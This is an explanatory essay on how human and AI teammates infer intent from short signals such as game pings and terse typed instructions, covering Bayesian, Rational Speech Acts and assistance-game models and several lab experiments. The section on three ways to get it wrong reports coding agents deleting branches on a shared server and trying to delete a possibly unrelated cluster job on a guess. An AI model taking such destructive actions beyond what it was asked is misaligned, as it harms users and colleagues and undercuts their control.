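# How AI Teammates Infer Human Intent from Sparse, Low-Bandwidth Signals

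## What a short signal says and what the receiver must supply

Teammates often coordinate through very short messages, such as a marker on a map, a two-word call, or an order that leaves most of the job unstated. The receiver infers the rest from the situation. Linguists and psychologists have studied this kind of inference between people for decades. It now matters in artificial intelligence too, because people send the same short messages to AI teammates in games and to AI software assistants with access to their files.

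In League of Legends, an online team game, a player can click on the pit where a dragon lives to make a marker appear on four teammates' maps. The same marker could be a call for everyone to come and attack the dragon, a request to watch the pit because the other team will want the dragon soon, or a warning to stay away because enemies are already waiting there.

League of Legends is a multiplayer online battle arena in which two teams of five fight across a map to destroy each other's base. Monsters such as the dragon live between the bases and strengthen the whole team that kills them, so teammates must keep deciding together whether a monster is worth a fight. The markers players place often fail to settle that decision. Cabreros (2022) wrote in *Patch 12.22 notes*, published by the game's developer, Riot Games, that things soon get confusing when everyone places markers at once. Riot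 therefore added a vote that lets teammates state whether they want to fight for a major monster when a player marks it.

### Signals and shared knowledge

A signal is anything one teammate does to tell another something, such as placing a marker, saying a word, making a gesture or giving an instruction. A low-bandwidth signal can carry only a few bits, so most of its meaning must come from context. The dragon marker is a ping, a marker that a player places on a game's map or scene, sometimes with a preset label such as "retreat". Players who can talk also use callouts and shot-calls. A callout is a short spoken code for where something is or what is happening, such as "two mid" for two enemies in the middle of the map, and listeners still have to decide what to do about it. A shot-call is a short spoken decision about what the whole team does next, such as "dragon now", and listeners may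 have to guess the reason for it.

That difference may affect results. *Pow-Wow* (2020), a study of messages between teammates in the bomb-laying game Pommerman, found that players in successful games preferred to talk about actions and often proposed one to their partner. In tied games, players sent more late messages describing what they saw. This is only a correlation, and a stalemate may give players more to describe.

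To fill the gaps, receivers draw on common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991) define in *Grounding in Communication* as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". Both sides must have the knowledge and know that they share it. Enfield, in *Common ground as a resource for social affiliation*, gives an example from a village in Laos. A woman on an outside kitchen veranda calls out, to nobody in particular, a request to turn off the water. A man inside the house gets up and flicks the switch that controls the outdoor pump. The woman didn't need to mention the man, the switch or the pump because the people inside were daily visitors who knew the routine, and she knew that they knew it.

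Some of this shared knowledge consists of conventions, which are pairings of signal and meaning that hold because both sides expect them to. In another of Enfield's examples, two friends who eat at Joe's every week at midday don't need to discuss the time or place. Preset ping labels are conventions supplied by a game's designers, but players also use pings to mean other things. *Less Talk, More Trust* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews and observed matches, reports League of Legends players placing the "Enemy Missing" ping on top of a teammate as a reproach. A receiver who knew only the label would misread the ping and look for an enemy.

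Teammates can also coordinate without a deliberate signal. Enfield filmed a woman who had just finished with a basket of betel nut, a stimulant that people chew, when another woman leaned forward and reached towards it. The first woman passed her the basket, then asked "You chew?", adding a Lao particle that marks a statement as a guess and invites the other person to confirm it. Passing the basket was an example of implicit coordination, which means fitting one's actions to a teammate's needs without waiting for a request. The woman acted on her guess before checking it, and a wrong guess would only have meant handing the basket to someone who didn't want it.

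### Four parts of intent

The receiver has to recover the sender's intent, which can be split into four parts: the action, the object, the extent (how far to go) and the limits (what the receiver must not do or risk along the way). Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a similar split in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, for which they trained AI players for the battle-arena game Honor of Kings. They break a call such as "Come And Kill The Dragon" into where to go, what to do and how long to keep at it, but they don't include limits. They had no exact duration for each call, so they gave the AI players a standard 20 seconds, within which people complete about 80% of such manoeuvres.

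*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest counterpart for typed instructions. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a command line. Ji, Zhang and colleagues point out that an instruction can leave open which operation to perform, which object to perform it on, and how broad or destructive the operation may be. "Clean up the old branch" leaves all of these at least partly open. A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and it can exist on the user's own machine, on a server that colleagues share, or on both.

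| Signal | Action | Object | Extent | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled ping on the dragon's pit | Missing | A place, but not whether the dragon or the enemies matter | Missing | Missing |
| Shot-call: "Come and kill the dragon" | Given | Given | Until the dragon is dead; how many should come is missing | Missing, e.g. whether to give up if the enemy team arrives |
| Typed: "Clean up the old branch" | Vague: delete, archive or merge | One branch, but several may be old | Missing: own copy, shared copy or both | Missing, e.g. whether to spare unfinished work |

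The typed instruction has as many words as the shot-call but specifies less. No row includes limits. People seldom state them, presumably because a competent partner would already know them.

### How much a ping can carry

Information theory puts a number on the gap. A signal that can take any of N equally likely forms carries log₂(N) bits. League of Legends offers eight labelled pings on its main menu. Gao and colleagues divide the Honor of Kings map into 144 cells to describe locations. Put the two together, and a ping of one type in one cell can take 8 × 144 = 1,152 forms:

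log₂(8) + log₂(144) ≈ 3 + 7.17 ≈ 10.2 bits

This is an upper bound, because players use some labels and places much more than others, and a predictable signal carries less information. Dividing the map into a hundred times as many cells would raise the bound by only about 6.6 bits.

Assigning each of five players to one of the 144 cells takes 5 × 7.17, or about 36 bits, without specifying any actions, their order or a condition for calling the plan off. A ping's ten bits are far too few to describe a full plan, but they are enough to pick one from about a thousand that both sides already have in mind, which is why pings work at all. The ten-bit count also leaves out the ping's timing, which gives the receiver a good deal of information.

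### How context narrows the readings

The unlabelled marker on the dragon's pit could mean three things. If all three were equally likely, the receiver would need another log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits of information to choose between them. That information comes from the receiver's knowledge of the match.

The receiver relies largely on the state of the game to interpret a signal. If most of the enemy team has just appeared at the far end of the map, there is little reason to warn anyone off, so "attack" is the natural reading. If the same enemies vanished from view half a minute ago, a warning makes sense. Nobody can attack a dragon that has not yet appeared, so a marker placed shortly before it does probably means "watch" or "get ready". An interpretation can also become outdated. Players told Lee and colleagues that the situation had often changed by the time they could answer a vote on a monster.

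Role determines what a signal means for each receiver, so the same call should produce different behaviour in different teammates. In an example from Gao and colleagues, two of the human players and one AI player should follow the call to kill the dragon, while another human and another AI player help more by clearing enemy troops from the top of the map. Role also matters outside games. Enfield notes that if a man or a child had reached for the betel basket, nobody would have taken it as the start of a chewing session.

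Whether a signal is clear depends on its context as well as its wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) therefore distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification. Ambiguity is a property of language, since words and sentences can have several meanings. An instruction is underspecified only if several readings remain after the receiver has considered the context. "Clean up the old branch" is well specified in a project with one old branch, if both sides know that cleaning up means deleting and that only the user's own copy will be affected. Formal models also compute a probability for each reading.

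All of this assumes that sender and receiver share the same context, which they often do not. For example, the sender may have noticed three enemies slip away while the receiver was fighting. The receiver then reasons soundly from outdated information and concludes, with some confidence, that the signal means "attack". Similarly, an agent can list every branch in a project within a second, but it does not know which ones the team agreed to drop in a meeting it did not attend.

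### Why senders keep it short

Senders keep messages short despite these risks, most obviously because they lack time. In a fast match, players rarely have the seconds to type, and Lee and colleagues saw several start a message, stop to react to the game and never send it. Even in unhurried conversation, people speak more slowly than they think. Enfield adopts the linguist Stephen Levinson's idea that inference gets around this limit, since the speaker can put a little of the meaning into words and let the listener infer the rest. Long messages also take up the receiver's attention, which is as scarce as the sender's during a fight.

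Brevity can therefore benefit the pair as a whole. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) argues that partners in conversation try to minimise their joint effort, so a speaker may offer a rough phrase and rely on the listener to accept it or help repair it. How certain they must be before moving on depends on the stakes. Clark and Brennan's standard is that both believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes".

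To apply that standard roughly, suppose that naming the exact branch, and the copy of it to delete, takes the user ten extra seconds, and that undoing a wrong deletion takes an hour. The short version then saves time on average only if the chance of a misreading is below 10 in 3,600, or about 1 in 360. The chance may well be that low between two colleagues who did the same job together last week, but this is much harder to believe of an agent that has only the project files to go on. The user of an agent also has less reason to be brief than the player in a fight. Clark and Brennan observe that delay, a serious problem in live talk, is not a problem in media such as letters and email, where the writer can revise before sending. The same is true of most typed instructions to agents.

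Extra words don't always help. *Voice Communication Analysis in Esports* (2024), which draws on advice from professional coaches, lists phrasings to avoid in competitive play, including "I think", because they make a call less clear and less directive. But "I think" also signals that the caller is unsure, which a teammate with better information might want to know before committing to the dragon.

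### Three ways to get it wrong

A signal can fail before the receiver interprets it. Clark and Brennan distinguish between listeners who did not notice an utterance, those who noticed it but did not hear it properly, and those who heard the words but did not understand what they meant. Pings fail at each of these points. A receiver who has noticed the signal and believes it is clear can still fail in three ways.

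One kind of error is a wrong reading, as when the marker meant "stay away" but the teammate attacks. She and her colleagues give the example of an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user asked it to request $30 from him. In a wrong-target error, the receiver acts on something other than the object the sender intended.

A receiver can also understand the requested action but misjudge its extent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Ji and colleagues call this error overscope, meaning action that is broader or more destructive than the task required, even when the agent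 has picked the correct target.

The remaining failure is not noticing that a signal has several possible readings. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster of computers. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. This is gap-filling, which means supplying the missing part of an instruction by assumption and acting on it. Even if the guess was right, acting on it was a failure, because the job could have belonged to someone else and the agent had no good reason to rule that out. Asking the sender a clarifying question to settle which reading was meant would have taken a few seconds, but a receiver asks only if it notices that more than one reading is possible.

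This failure often causes the other two, and it is harder to detect. A lucky guess produces the same result as understanding, so a test that scores only results will miss the failure. A record of actions does not show whether the receiver overlooked the other readings or saw them and guessed. The sender will also have trouble noticing. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, people normally accept a phrase by letting the conversation continue, and a teammate who starts work without asking a question looks the same as one who has understood.

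## Formal models of inferring a goal from a signal

Formal models assign a probability to each possible meaning of a ping rather than selecting a single one. The receiver can use these probabilities to decide whether to act, hold back or ask. Psychologists, linguists and roboticists have built such models, most of which extend Bayes' rule.

The unlabelled ping on the dragon's pit could mean "attack", "watch" or "danger". Suppose that, from the state of the match alone, the receiver gives these goals probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the ping appears. The receiver also estimates that the sender would use a bare ping 60% of the time for an attack, 30% for a request to watch and 90% for a warning. These numbers are invented, but a high rate for warnings is reasonable because picking a label from a menu takes time that a player who sees a teammate walking into an ambush may not have.

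### Bayes' rule over goals

Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers:

P(goal | ping) = P(ping | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all goals)

| Goal | Prior | Chance of a bare ping | Product | Posterior | Payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.53 | +10 |
| Watch | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Danger | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.32 | −20 |

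The products add up to 0.57, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior, the probability after the ping. The ping mainly halves the probability of "watch" and raises that of "danger" from a fifth to nearly a third. The probability of "attack" hardly changes.

The expected value of attacking weights each payoff by its posterior:

0.526 × 10 + 0.158 × 0 − 0.316 × 20 ≈ −1.05

The receiver should hold back, because holding back has a value of 0 and attacking has an expected value below 0. "Attack" is more likely than the other two readings combined, but a mistaken attack into an ambush loses twice as much as a good one gains.

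### Inverse planning

Bayes' rule leaves open where the chance of a signal under each goal comes from. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, derive it from the assumption that people pursue their goals more or less efficiently. The observer works out a plan for each possible goal, asks how probable the observed movement would be under that plan, and puts the answers into Bayes' rule:

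P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". In the mazes, each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where an action's value is the negative of the total penalty still to come. An agent with a high β nearly always takes the shortest path. At β = 0 it wanders at random, so the observer learns nothing about its goal from its path. The observer can also learn from what the agent did not do. If a gap in a wall leads straight to goal B and the agent walks round the wall, B becomes less likely, because an agent heading for B would probably have used the gap.

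Suppose the sender in the dragon example takes a step just after pinging. For a sender who wants to attack, a step towards the pit is two steps better than a step away, and for one who fears an ambush it is two steps worse. With β = 1, the probability of stepping towards the pit is about 0.88 for the first sender and 0.12 for the second. It is 0.5 for a sender who only wants someone to watch the pit, because that sender has no preference. A receiver who sees one step towards the pit learns more from it than from the ping. The probability of "attack" rises from 0.53 to 0.80, the probability of "danger" falls from 0.32 to 0.06, and attacking is now worth about +6.7.

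In a real match the sender's goal may change. Baker and colleagues allow for this with a second version of the model, in which the agent switches goals with probability γ after each action, so older actions count for less as evidence of the current goal. If a sender who wanted the dragon spots three enemies and gives up on it, a receiver who assumes γ is near 0 will be slow to notice the change.

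A harder problem is that the agents in Baker and colleagues' model always see the whole maze. A player may walk towards the pit only because they haven't seen the enemies waiting there, and a receiver using this model would count the step as evidence against danger. Baker and colleagues outline a fuller version that also infers beliefs, but they did not build it for these experiments.

### Rational Speech Acts

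A ping takes almost no effort to place and changes nothing on the map, so efficiency of movement cannot explain why the sender chose it. We can explain the choice only by comparing it with the other signals the sender could have used. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned this idea into equations, and the resulting family of models is called Rational Speech Acts (RSA).

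Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, explain it with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither. A speaker who can say only "hat" or "glasses" says "my friend has glasses". Most people pick the face with glasses only, since a speaker who meant the other one would have said "hat". The model reaches the same answer in three layers:

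- **Literal listener:** P(meaning | signal) = 1 ÷ (number of meanings the signal fits)
- **Speaker:** P(signal | meaning) ∝ exp(α × (log of the literal listener's probability for that meaning − cost of the signal))
- **Pragmatic listener:** P(meaning | signal) ∝ the speaker's P(signal | meaning) × P(meaning)

Suppose one face has only glasses and another has glasses and a hat. A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each face a probability of 1/2, while "hat" identifies the second face. The parameter α measures how strictly the speaker picks the best signal. If α is 1 and we ignore the effort of speaking, a speaker who means the face with both will say "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third of the time. A speaker who means the glasses-only face can only say "glasses". With equal priors, a pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" gives the glasses-only face a probability of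 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

The cost term comes from Frank and Goodman's *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), though they held it constant in their own experiments. It matters a great deal for pings because a bare ping fits all three goals and a label fits only one. If labels were as easy to place as bare pings, the sender would use a bare ping a quarter of the time whatever the goal, and the receiver would learn nothing from it. The example's bare-ping probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 follow if the labels for attack, watch and danger have costs of about 1.5, 0.25 and 3.3 on the model's scale. The danger label has the highest cost because the sender needs it when there is least time.

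If the game's designers add a one-click danger ping that takes the sender no extra effort, the chance of a bare ping under "danger" drops from 0.9 to 0.25, the posteriors become 0.68, 0.20 and 0.11, and attacking is worth about +4.5. The receiver reads the same bare ping differently by pragmatic inference, because the sender had an easy way to warn and did not use it. A receiver who took the ping literally would stay at the priors in both versions of the game, value an attack at 5 − 4 = +1, and attack, which is a mistake in the original version.

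### Joint utility and the "Imagined We"

RSA depends on the sender having had a better signal available. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021) point out that when every feature of the target fits other items equally well, the receiver has no informative alternative signal to reason from, so another layer of reasoning doesn't reduce the ambiguity.

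People often manage anyway, by considering who ought to do what. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, give the example of someone at a table who exclaims "the glass!", whereupon the other person moves their own glass back from the edge. If the glass in danger had been the speaker's, the speaker would have moved it. Their model, the Imagined We, has each partner imagine how a single planner looking down on both of them would direct the pair. A signal is then worth whatever the actions it leads to are worth:

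P(signal | goal) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the signal)

Expected utility of the signal = Σ over actions of P(action | signal) × U(action, goal)

P(action | signal) = Σ over goals of P(action | goal) × P(goal | signal)

The last term is Bayes' rule again. U is the joint utility, which is the value to the team after accounting for both partners' effort, so the receiver can rule out requests that the sender could have carried out alone with less effort.

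Stacy and colleagues tested the Imagined We model in simulations on a grid where only the signaller knew which item was the target. Both players received a reward of 8 for reaching it, minus 1 for each step, and the signaller could name just one feature, a colour or a shape. With nine items on the grid, every feature of the target fitted at least one other item. The Imagined We earned 71.5% of what a perfectly informed pair could earn, compared with 3.7% for a version of RSA extended to act and 19.4% for a model with joint utility but no pragmatic reasoning. Even the shallowest Imagined We pair beat the deepest RSA pair. The size of the gap may differ on other tasks, because the team designed the grid and both rival models, and analysed only trials in which signalling was the best move. Yun and colleagues did find that people chose signals by joint utility in a similar grid, at least on the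 easier trials.

In the dragon example, suppose the sender is standing beside the pit and can see it clearly. The sender has little reason to ask the receiver to watch it, since the sender can easily do that already. Dropping "watch" raises the probability of "attack" to 0.63 and of "danger" to 0.38. The receiver is now more confident in the most likely reading, but the value of attacking falls from −1.05 to −1.25 because the discarded reading was the harmless one.

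### Assistance games

An assistance game combines inferring what a person wants and helping them achieve it into one two-player problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it, which it updates by watching what the human does.

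At least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot needs no other record of the history. If the robot has to act alone and can learn nothing more about θ, its best strategy is to maximise the reward averaged over its belief. The same rule kept the receiver out of the dragon's pit, whereas acting on the most likely goal would have sent it in.

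A person can gain by teaching the robot, even when teaching earns less at first. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A person who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 would earn 1.02 by making two staples and 1.00 by making one of each. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas after seeing one of each, it would make 50 of both, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. A robot that assumed the person was only maximizing the value of the two supplies they made would misread the demonstration.

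Most early work on assistance games considered about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint strategy's reward in the long run, unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

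The definition also leaves out how teammates coordinate their strategies, a step they cannot skip. An optimal pair of strategies is the best the two could do if they agreed on everything beforehand. For example, a team could use bare pings for attacks and labels for warnings, or the reverse, and either convention works if both sides follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work how two independent players come to follow the same convention.

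### What a question is worth

So far the receiver has had only two options. The third is to ask. If a question costs 1 and the receiver attacks only when told to, asking is worth

0.526 × 10 − 1 ≈ 4.26

against 0 for holding back and −1.05 for attacking. Asking wins because it keeps the good attacks and avoids the ambushes.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Waiting beats the better of the other two by

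Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the human and π(U) is the chance that the human allows it. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative. For the dragon it comes to 5.26, the most the receiver should pay for an answer. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, reach the same quantity from linguistics and call it expected regret, the loss a person risks by taking the best option now instead of waiting until they know everything. The receiver's best option now is to hold back, which forgoes 10 points on the 53% of occasions when the sender wanted an attack. In their model the probability of asking rises smoothly with this regret.

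The figure of 5.26 holds only if the answer is reliable. If the answer is wrong or misheard one time in ten, the net value of asking falls to about 3.1, and at an error rate of about 37%, asking is no better than holding back. A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to go ahead if it also thinks the human may choose badly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result for a person whose rationality is limited: the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

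Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned the same comparison into a rule for LookOut, an email assistant that guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The assistant does nothing if the probability is low, asks if it is in between and acts if it is high. The payoffs determine the two thresholds. For the dragon, if "danger" stays twice as likely as "watch", the receiver should do nothing when the probability of "attack" is below 10%, ask between 10% and about 92%, and attack above that. If the penalty for an ambush were 3 points instead of 20, the receiver should attack without asking at the original 53%. *Value of Information* (2026) criticises agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a hand-set level, because a level tuned for one set of payoffs fails under another.

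Delay makes asking less valuable. If an attack will still yield V when the answer arrives, asking is worth 0.526 × V − 1. Suppose V starts at 10 and falls by one point a second as the enemy team closes in. Asking is then worth about 2.7 if the answer takes three seconds, and almost nothing if it takes eight. The band in which asking is best also narrows, running from 20% to about 67% once V has halved. The receiver who saw the sender step towards the pit has even less reason to wait. Asking beats attacking there by only 0.3, so a delay that reduces the payoff by 4% is enough to make attacking the better choice.

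Holding back can also lose points. Suppose the sender has already engaged the dragon and, if the call was for help and nobody comes, will die and lose the team 10 points. Holding back is now worth −5.3. If the answer would come too late to use, asking is worth −6.3, and the receiver should attack despite expecting to lose a point. Horvitz makes the same argument for a rushed user, who is harmed more by a missed service, so the assistant should act at a lower probability.

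A receiver can save some of this time by choosing when to ask. Macke (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, recommends asking only when the agent is still uncertain and has to commit. In one of Macke's examples, the teammate's movements fit two goals until step 9, but the agent's own routes to those goals diverge at step 6. Asking before step 6 is premature because the agent would do the same thing either way and may learn the answer by watching. Short questions also save time. *Timing the Message* (2025) describes a driving assistant whose full explanation of a car merging from the right may take too long to say and understand. Similarly, "dragon?" is quicker to say and understand than a full sentence.

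### When the model of the sender is wrong

All of these values depend on assumptions about the sender that calculation cannot check. If this sender used bare pings for fewer than 75% of warnings, instead of the assumed 90%, attacking would be better than holding back. It follows from the model that a receiver with the stated beliefs should hold back, but not that players ping at those rates or that any person or machine reasons this way. In their account of RSA, Goodman and Frank model listeners who assume that speakers are rational, and treat how rational speakers really are under time pressure as a separate question. Experiments with people can test both whether listeners make this assumption and how rational speakers are.

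A receiver can also be wrong about what the sender is trying to do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two kinds of person. A literal human simply pursues the goal, and a pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach a literal robot what the goal is. Each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of human it expects. Milli and Dragan prove that, whatever the task, the payoffs U(human, robot) rank as follows:

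U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

In the proof, a pedagogic human does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is the best response to that human. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal human. A literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best response to that human. So a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human, and Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is more robust.

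The dragon gives a way to test that conclusion. Let the literal sender be the hurried one from the original example, and let a careful sender behave identically except for labelling every warning. The receiver always understands labels. A receiver who expects the hurried sender holds back on a bare ping, while one who expects the careful sender attacks. Averaged over every occasion, with or without a label, the payoffs are:

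| Receiver expects | Sender is careful | Sender is hurried |
|---|---|---|
| A careful sender | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| A hurried sender | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The ranking holds, since 5.0 ≥ 2.0 ≥ 2.0 ≥ 1.4. But it compares mistakes about two different senders, and a designer can choose only the receiver. Wrongly expecting haste loses 3 points compared with the right model, while wrongly expecting care loses only 0.6, so expecting care scores higher on average if more than one sender in six is careful. The theorem guarantees the literal receiver a better worst case, 2.0 against 1.4. That is a good reason to prefer the literal receiver where a single mistake could be ruinous, but a weaker reason in a game with many rounds.

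The second inequality also requires the teacher to adapt successfully to a literal receiver. In Stacy and colleagues' simulations, the worst pairing was a signaller who reasoned two levels deep with a receiver who did no pragmatic reasoning. That signaller chooses signals for a partner who reasons more than its actual partner does, and the theorem does not cover this case. A literal AI teammate is therefore a safe choice only if people know that it interprets them literally.

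Milli and Dragan's stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which 60 people walked across grids whose coloured tiles were either safe or costly, some of them knowing that a learner would watch. A robot then had to guess from these demonstrations which of eight sets of rules applied. The literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better. Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. Yet when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, which the literal robot handled better.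 This favours literal reading in one small task with eight possible answers, and it is unknown how far the result extends to pings.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan show why with an example that has two goals and three signals. One model assigns the observed signals four times the probability that the other does, but is worse at inferring the goals behind them. The less predictive model's errors concern a signal that only ever accompanies one goal, so they don't affect the inference. For the signal that both goals produce, that model gives the more likely goal a higher probability, while the better predictor gives both goals equal probability. Similarly, a receiver could predict very well how often a teammate pings and still be no better at telling an attack from a warning.

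## Laboratory experiments on people using minimal signals

Two people who want the same thing and can see the same scene can coordinate using a single plain token, and can even reverse its meaning from one trial to the next. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) demonstrated this with a computer game that gave players no words, gestures or pictures.

### Bananas and scorpions

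The two players look at three boxes from opposite sides. Each box holds either a banana, which both players want, or a scorpion, which both want to avoid. Only the sender can see inside the boxes, and only the receiver can open a box, by placing an axe on it. The sender can help only by putting white tokens on top of boxes. Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are, but not which boxes hold them. In half the trials, a wall hides the shadows from the receiver, and the sender knows this.

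Twenty-two students played 64 trials each, with a new random partner in each trial. In the four most important scenes, the boxes always held two bananas and one scorpion. The last two columns show how often senders marked the scorpion, first in live play and then in a second experiment without feedback.

| Tokens | Axes | Wall | Live play | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No | 2% | 0% |
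| 1 | 2 | No | 91% | 56% |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 48% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | No | 32% | 38% |

Senders with two tokens marked both bananas. If a sender with one token marks a banana, the receiver is sure of that banana but has only an even chance of finding the other in the remaining two boxes. Marking the scorpion secures both bananas, provided the receiver understands that the token now means "leave this one". The receiver can infer this from the two banana shadows, one token and two axes that both players can see.

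If the receiver has only one axe, the pair can win only one banana, and either way of marking can win it. In that case, most senders went back to marking a banana, which is also the safer choice if the receiver takes the token at face value. Misyak and colleagues compare the token to the verb "dust", which means adding something in "dust the cake" and removing something in "dust the trophy".

On the first relevant trial, before players could have learned the reversed meaning by trial and error, marking the scorpion was already the most common choice, and receivers most often read the mark correctly. Neither rate differed significantly from later trials. The practice rounds had contained only one banana, so any habit that players brought from them would have favoured marking the banana instead.

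The result with the wall is more mixed. Misyak and colleagues take the fall from 91% to 48% as evidence that players reason from common ground, since a sender who relied on private knowledge would have kept marking the scorpion. But senders still marked it nearly half the time, although the receiver could not know how many bananas there were. When there was only one banana, senders almost always put their single token on it. Since one and two bananas were equally common, a lone token with the wall in place marked a banana about three times in four and a scorpion the rest of the time, and the receiver could not tell which.

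The second experiment removed live partners and feedback. Sixteen students placed tokens and, on another day, 16 others interpreted them without learning what was in the boxes. With one token and two axes, 56% of the senders' signals marked the scorpion. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes 45% of the time and treated the token as marking a banana 33% of the time. Because a program paired signals with receivers at random, these rates imply that both sides used the same convention in only about 39% of trials. In about 18%, the receiver opened the scorpion's box because they took the token to mark a banana. About 72% of participants used the reversed meaning, in which the token marks a box to avoid, at least once. Most people can therefore think of it unaided, but two strangers can't rely on each other to do so at the same time.

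Practicing together can help a group, but it can also make the group rigid. In *The spontaneous creation of systems of conventions*, groups playing the same kind of game started with different sets of cases and developed conventions that suited those cases. The groups then carried these conventions into new settings where the conventions did not fit.

Players in the banana game could infer everything they needed from the scene, but in other cases partners have to rely on shared memories. In *Semantic extension in a novel communication system*, Smith, Bowerman and Smith (2025) had 107 pairs communicate by choosing among four geometric shapes, first to pick out shapes and later to convey colours, objects and emotions. A pair that had used a star for "pink" could use it again for a pig. Pairs did this better if each shape had reliably appeared in one colour early on, because both partners had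 then learned the same association. Pairs varied more in how they extended the shapes to emotions than to objects, presumably because people agree less about which colour goes with happiness than about the colour of a pig.

### Who would fetch it

In a 2021 workshop paper, Yun and colleagues tested whether senders also rely on joint utility to make a short signal clear. Each participant saw a grid with five coloured shapes and knew which one was the target. The participant could walk to the target or name one feature, such as "circle", and leave the receiver to fetch it. Reaching the target earned $0.40, each step cost $0.05, and the signal was free. The target was always close to the receiver, so signalling was the cheapest option if the receiver understood the signal.

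Another item, which shared a feature with the target, lay between the two players. A barrier near either the receiver or the sender determined which of them could reach this item more easily. If both items were circles and the barrier was near the receiver, the sender could fetch the middle one more easily, so "circle" had to mean the other one.

In the simple trials, this reasoning left one feature that identified the target. Participants named that feature in 91.4% of trials when the barrier was near the receiver and 77.1% when it was near the sender. They also decided faster when it was near the receiver, in about 4.9 seconds rather than 7.0. The effect is modest, since people already favoured the same word when the barrier gave them no reason to.

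In the difficult trials, both features of the target still fitted another item after the sender had ruled out the middle one. Participants then needed pragmatic inference as well as joint utility, and the barrier made no significant difference to their choices (65.4% against 62.6%). Yun and colleagues suggest that five items may have been too many, as earlier experiments on pragmatic inference usually had three. The barrier still cut decision times from about 8.2 seconds to 6.9, so participants probably noticed it but could not complete the reasoning.

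The barrier's position had the opposite effect on Yun and colleagues' Rational Speech Acts simulation from its effect on people. In the simple trials, the simulation chose the best signal 17.5% of the time when the barrier was near the sender and never when it was near the receiver. The simulation treated a receiver who heard "circle" as equally likely to walk to either circle, regardless of distance. The barrier made one of those walks longer, which lowered the signal's value in the simulation but made its meaning clearer to people. This mismatch counts against a model that considers walking distance only after interpreting the word, but it does not show that people avoid pragmatic inference.

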